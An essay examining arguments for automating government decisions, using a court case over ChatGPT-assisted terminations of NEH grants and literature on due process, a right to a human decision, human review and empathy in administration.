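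ChatGPT labeled an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome and the digitizing of old Boston Pops concerts as related to DEI. Fox combined its labels with the staff's ratings, and 1,057 grants ended because this process had marked them as related to DEI. Nobody told the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. He objected to some of them anyway, and Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him.

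McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing scholars for viewpoints the government disliked, and violated equal protection by classifying grants by race, religion, sex and other protected traits. She also held that DOGE had made the decisions without authority from Congress, which had given control of the grants to the endowment's chairperson. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear them. So although the case includes detail about a chatbot, it doesn't settle how arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to the use of one.

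The government appealed on July 6, 2026, a day before the deadline, but has to comply with the ruling in the meantime, according to ACLS. The scholarly groups have also filed their own appeal over closed offices and programs. ACLS reported in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) that this appeal was due for argument on May 29.

Almost none of Coglianese's conditions held here. He defends systems that an agency has trained for a purpose, audited, and tested against the existing process. Nobody tested Fox's prompt, and nobody could have tested it properly, because without a definition of DEI there were no right answers to compare its results with. The closest thing to validation came later, when McDonald testified under oath that several of the explanations lawyers showed him made no sense or misdescribed the grant. The objective also contradicted the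 statute, in which Congress told the endowment to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record, and none of them mentioned AI. The use of ChatGPT came out only after McMahon ordered the government to produce more.

The essay expressly warns that the First Amendment and equal protection limit what agencies can do with algorithms, so it would be unfair to treat the case as a refutation. But the case does challenge the essay's argument about objectives. Fox's question didn't mention race, religion or sex. McMahon still found that the government had used explicit classifications, because ChatGPT's explanations showed that in hundreds of instances it had answered yes only because a project concerned a particular group. It marked a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a program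 for veterans in West Texas, because that one "focuses on veterans". Fox had accidentally carried out something close to the test of changing one entry and running the model again.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any such classifications. McMahon rejected this on the grounds that an AI tool's classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once officials adopt them. That supports Coglianese's view that people remain responsible for automated systems. It also seems right, because an agency that could blame its software would have a reason to buy software that nobody could control.

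The equal protection ruling may be easier to attack on appeal than the other two because the process sorted projects by their subject. A white historian of Black newspapers would have lost a grant too, and a higher court might see that as only a free speech problem. The evidence of discrimination did go well beyond ChatGPT's output. Fox's own search terms named protected groups, and he testified that a film about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race". But discrimination was also unusually easy to prove because ChatGPT's output included written reasons. A scoring algorithm that produced only a number could have made the same distinctions and left much less evidence. It would be bad if the government could improve its legal position by using tools that record fewer reasons.

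A more accurate algorithm would not have made the grant terminations lawful. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the DEI label was correct, since the government had no right to end grants on that basis. A better algorithm would have spared the projects on Roman laws and the Boston Pops, but it would also have made the discrimination more efficient by picking out the projects on slavery and the Holocaust more reliably.

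The case also raises the question of whom an automated system should be accountable to. The government told the court that it was pursuing the goals of "a democratically elected political branch", meaning the presidency. Coglianese counts White House review of new regulations as a source of democratic accountability. His conditions give priority to the statute, as the court did. But a program will carry out an objective equally well whether it comes from the president or Congress, and the people who write the objective may work for the president.

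Human officials are less obedient than machines, and in this case that helped. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to move quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". In the essay's terms, this foot-dragging is shirking, which automation is supposed to prevent. But McDonald was trying to save grants that fell within the purposes Congress had set, and the people hurrying him had no legal authority to end them. He failed, though his emails and testimony later helped the scholars win. If a fully automated agency were given the same unlawful objective, there might be nobody who could object.

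## Why a right to human empathy and not a right to a human decision?

Coglianese thinks people facing life-altering decisions need a human to listen to them, but that a machine can still make the decision. He starts from two Supreme Court cases about what government owes people before it stops their benefits.

### *Goldberg* and *Mathews*

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after sending a letter with its reasons and seven days' notice. The family could answer in writing but couldn't speak to the official who made the final decision. A proper hearing came only after the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated due process. People on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait for a hearing, so the city had to let them speak and question any witnesses against them before it cut them off.

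Six years later the Court refused to extend this to disability benefits. A man named Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency wrote that he seemed to have recovered. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability, but his benefits ended anyway. He could have asked for a hearing afterwards, though people typically waited more than a year for the result. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) found this procedure adequate after weighing three factors:

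1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the current procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

The majority reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on poverty, that these decisions rest mostly on doctors' reports, and that giving everyone a hearing beforehand would be expensive. Justice Brennan's dissent notes that in the meantime the bank foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, they lost their furniture, and the whole family slept in one bed.

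Coglianese calls the *Mathews* test "almost entirely devoid" of attention to listening, caring and concern. He says *Goldberg* at least put people in front of a "theoretically empathic" judge. This is fair to *Mathews* but a little generous to *Goldberg*. In *Goldberg*, the Court did discuss dignity, but it also said the early hearing had "one function only", to prevent mistaken terminations. Its reasons for letting people speak were practical. Many welfare recipients couldn't write well enough to make their case, and someone speaking can respond to whatever seems to worry the official.

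### An automated system under the *Mathews* test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency reviews 10,000 people on disability benefits each year. It can leave the decisions to officials, automate them, or automate them and also spend $60 per person on a conversation with an official who cannot change the result.

| | Officials decide | System decides | System decides, official listens |
|---|---|---|---|
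| People who wrongly lose benefits | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Cost | $4 million | $0.5 million | $1.1 million |

Each person's stake is the same in every column. The automated system does better on the other two factors because it makes fewer mistakes and costs less, which is why Coglianese expects automation to pass the test "quite easily". The conversations prevent no mistakes and cost $600,000, so a court applying *Mathews* would have no reason to require them, however much they meant to the people involved.

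Coglianese's comparison leaves out half of the second factor. Courts also have to consider what further safeguards would achieve, and a system that is more accurate than the officials might still need some. Suppose the system is about to cut off 2,000 people, 400 of them wrongly, and that a $300 hearing for each person would catch half of the mistakes. The hearings would cost $600,000 and prevent 200 wrongful terminations, or $3,000 for each one prevented, which is two months' income for someone who gets $1,500 a month. *Mathews* might well require such hearings without any new right. But the Court also said that due process rules should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so the test offers little to people whose problem is unusual.

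### The case against a right to a human decision

Some judges might respond to automation by recognizing a right to have a person decide. Coglianese objects that human decisions may be worse, as with the Social Security judges whose grant rates differed so widely, and that such a right would keep all the flaws of human judgment to preserve one virtue, empathy. He adds that a human decision might not provide empathy anyway, since "not all human decisions are necessarily empathic ones".

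Coglianese refers readers to Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, for a fuller treatment. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right.

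Much of Huq's argument concerns what human reviewers actually do. In several studies, probation officers who overrode a statistical risk score made the predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. Huq also doubts that human decisions are always better for dignity. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine and judge their failings in a few minutes, and might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them. Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning one from a system that has sound training data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. This right would apply only where machines are suitable, which Huq thinks excludes decisions with an ethical component.

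That exception may be larger than it sounds. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticize arguments that start from how badly people decide. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. If so, it could be wrong to put an algorithm in charge even if its error rate is lower than an official's.

Huq is also an awkward ally for Coglianese, because several of his arguments against a right to a human decision count against a right to human empathy too. Huq writes that demanding a human reviewer may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that what strikes us as dehumanizing may seem mundane to our children. He adds in a footnote that giving officials more room for empathy would also give them more room for bias. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese reviews Huq's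 article very favorably and quotes the "aesthetic preference" passage with apparent approval, but doesn't mention the right to empathy that he himself proposed.

Coglianese has an answer to the point about bias, since an official who listens but doesn't decide can't bring prejudice into the decision. But having no influence on the decision also means the official can't help anyone get a better one.

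### What the right would require

Coglianese wants agencies to offer human contact alongside automated decisions when the stakes are high. Booking a campsite or filing taxes online can stay fully automated. In the 2022 version in The Regulatory Review, he says people deserve "human-to-human interaction when confronting life-altering decisions", and expects agencies to take the lead in providing it. If they don't, courts may have to decide when and how they must. His model is *Goldberg*, where the Court found welfare important enough to require a hearing before benefits ended. Later courts could similarly identify the interests that call for "supplemental engagement and assistance".

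This leaves most of the right undefined. A parent whom a child-abuse algorithm flags for investigation has at least as much to lose as a benefits claimant, and may never learn about the flag. What counts as life-altering is also unclear. A $40 cut in monthly food stamps is an annoyance in some households and means skipped meals in others, so the agency might have to talk to people about their circumstances just to determine whether the right applies.

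Finding a remedy is harder still. Suppose an agency correctly refused a claim but nobody listened to the claimant. Paying the claim would be strange, since the claimant doesn't qualify. A judge could order an official to talk with the claimant but couldn't make the official care. A judge could check whether the agency offered an appointment, how long people waited, and whether the official had read the file. An enforceable version would therefore be a right to human contact, in the hope that it leads to empathy.

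Sofia Ranchordás, a scholar of administrative law, makes a more concrete proposal in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022). She defines empathy as the ability to relate to others and understand a situation from several perspectives. Before a decision, agencies would design forms and websites for people with different skills and needs, and help those who can't manage them. Afterwards, they would forgive some good-faith mistakes, such as an error on a benefits form. This can change who gets paid, and agencies could do much of it without a conversation in every case. It would probably help more people than a sympathetic phone call after a refusal.

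### Mercy and missing facts

In endnote 51, Coglianese accepts that compassion may sometimes require an official to override an automated system. He worries that exceptions could "swallow automated rules", so he suggests that the system also report a confidence level. Officials could then show mercy only where that level is low.

Imagine a disability system that pays anyone whose estimated probability of qualifying is at least 0.5. It refuses Ana, whose estimate is 0.48, and Ben, whose estimate is 0.03. If the estimates are accurate, 48 of every 100 people with records like Ana's qualify, compared with 3 of every 100 with records like Ben's. An official will therefore find 16 times as many mistakes per file by reviewing files like Ana's as by reviewing files like Ben's, so Coglianese's rule makes sense as a way to use limited staff time.

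But Ben has severe epilepsy. He is treated at a free clinic that keeps its notes on paper, and the system has only his electronic records, which mention an old knee injury. With the clinic's notes, his estimate would be 0.9. The system's confidence doesn't account for what is missing from the record. Under the endnote's rule, an official could listen kindly while Ben described his seizures but would then have to leave the refusal in place.

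Huq retells a similar, real case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

Ben doesn't need mercy, because he qualifies. Mercy is for people who don't qualify but whose circumstances are so bad that an official wants to help anyway. The system would often refuse them with high confidence, so the endnote's rule would exclude them too, and an agency may have no legal power to pay them. The rule mostly helps people like Ana, whose cases are doubtful.

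The essay separates empathy from accuracy too sharply. Coglianese writes that hearings "might not be all that good at achieving accurate outcomes", but this compares a hearing with a machine, and an agency could use both. He concedes in the same endnote that people and machines together may sometimes make fewer errors than either alone. The official who hears about Ben's seizures could get the clinic's notes, add them to the file and run the system again. The machine would still make the decision, so Coglianese could accept this without giving up anything important. He would only have to let new evidence trigger the second run, however high the system's confidence in its first result. Missing evidence isn't rare among people who appeal. According to figures in *Mathews*, about 30 to 40 percent of appealed disability cases in fiscal 1973 involved fresh medical examinations.

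Huq considers allowing appeals only for near misses like Ana's, but is skeptical even of those, because reviewers would add errors of their own, some people would lie, and those with money and education would be likelier to appeal. If the data are incomplete, Huq would rather fix them for everyone. An agency that keeps missing free clinics should do that, but it may take years, and Ben needs the money now. Running the system again on documented evidence also avoids some of the problems with human overrides, because the official doesn't have to guess whether Ben deserves to win. It works less well for facts the system can't take in, which a person would have to judge.

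### Does being heard help if it changes nothing?

Coglianese relies on procedural justice research, which has found that people more readily accept even unfavorable decisions when officials let them speak and treat them fairly. Huq notes that critics have challenged the evidence that such treatment makes people more law-abiding later. The case for a right to empathy, though, depends more on whether people value speaking when it can't affect the outcome.

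A 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this by setting work targets for students. Some students could give their views before the target was final, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke, even though they could no longer change anything. Those who spoke beforehand thought it was fairest. So being heard seems to have some value in itself, but people value it more when it might make a difference. The students also had much less at stake than someone who could lose a disability pension.

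In a more recent paper, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which Americans read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. Participants rated human judges as fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could come close to, or even match, the rating of a human judge who did not.

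An exploratory analysis suggested that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Whether the judge would understand the person or give them a voice mattered less. Coglianese thinks machines will be more accurate than humans but less understanding. If the finding holds for agencies, people may become comfortable with automated decisions once they believe the system is accurate, and miss the human less than he expects. But the participants were judging stories about strangers, and someone who has just lost their own income may feel differently.

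A follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested an arrangement in which a person consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this eliminated the difference in perceived fairness even when the person barely looked at the case. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants and partial among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

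The same could happen with empathy. If a brief human presence is enough to reassure most people, an agency could satisfy a right to empathy with little effort and without correcting its mistakes. People like Ben might even be less likely to appeal after a kind conversation. This is a strong reason to give whoever listens the power to reopen the case.

### Does empathy need a human?

Coglianese writes that "humans will still be good at listening and empathizing", and mentions only in an endnote that technologists were trying to build empathy into machines. Language models have since become very good at writing sympathetic replies. In four experiments by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), 556 participants rated replies by AI and by humans to people's accounts of personal experiences. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis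 responders and even when they knew which replies were written by AI.

The participants in those experiments were judging replies to someone else. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies. People who were told that a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than people who knew that it came from an AI. Participants also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement.

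These results support Coglianese's insistence on a human, though for a different reason from his. People may not be better than AI at finding the right words, but it matters to us that someone has taken the trouble. So an agency would undermine the right if it gave its "empathy workers" a chatbot's script to read. In the same studies, people who merely suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic.

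### Will automation free staff to listen?

Coglianese expects automation to relieve officials of paperwork and leave them more time for the public. He quotes a report estimating that federal employees spend only 2 percent of their time (about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week) communicating with people outside their agencies.

Some of the time savings may be real. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports a State Department official's estimate that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week. If typical federal employees saved that much time and spent it all talking to the public, they would spend three and a half times as long doing so as they do now. But an agency can also use the savings to employ fewer people.

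The Social Security Administration announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, and it expanded automated answering on its national phone line that year. This shows that an agency can automate its contact with the public while losing the staff who would listen to people. It doesn't show that automation destroys jobs, because the cuts were part of a government-wide drive to shrink the workforce.

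At the Agriculture Department, the IT program manager Rudolf Rojas said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about AI agents for IT and security work, not for refusing benefits, and he wanted them to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. But his remark reverses Coglianese's prediction, since the shortage of staff is the reason for automating. Officials will probably have time for the public only where a legislature pays for it or a court requires it, which makes the legal right more important than Coglianese's hopeful account of automation suggests.

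### What current rules require

Governments have mostly chosen human review. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important AI decisions. Many of these endorsements are only guidelines. For example, the White House's nonbinding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favor of a human "where appropriate".

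Under the current federal guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, agencies are to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, again "when appropriate". State courts have also set some limits on automation. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community.

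Human review can be superficial in practice. According to a report that Pasquale quotes, Nevada's plan for AI-drafted unemployment rulings requires a referee who disagrees with a draft to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations are a good way to find faults in the tool, but they also give a busy referee a reason to agree with the draft.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't define a significant effect or say how good the human review has to be, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out. One of its exceptions, for decisions that a national law authorizes with suitable safeguards, could cover many government benefits.

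No American court or legislature appears to have adopted a right to human empathy. The closest equivalent may be a clause in Article 22 of the GDPR that covers automated decisions based on a contract or on consent. It guarantees people a chance to express their point of view, but it also guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.
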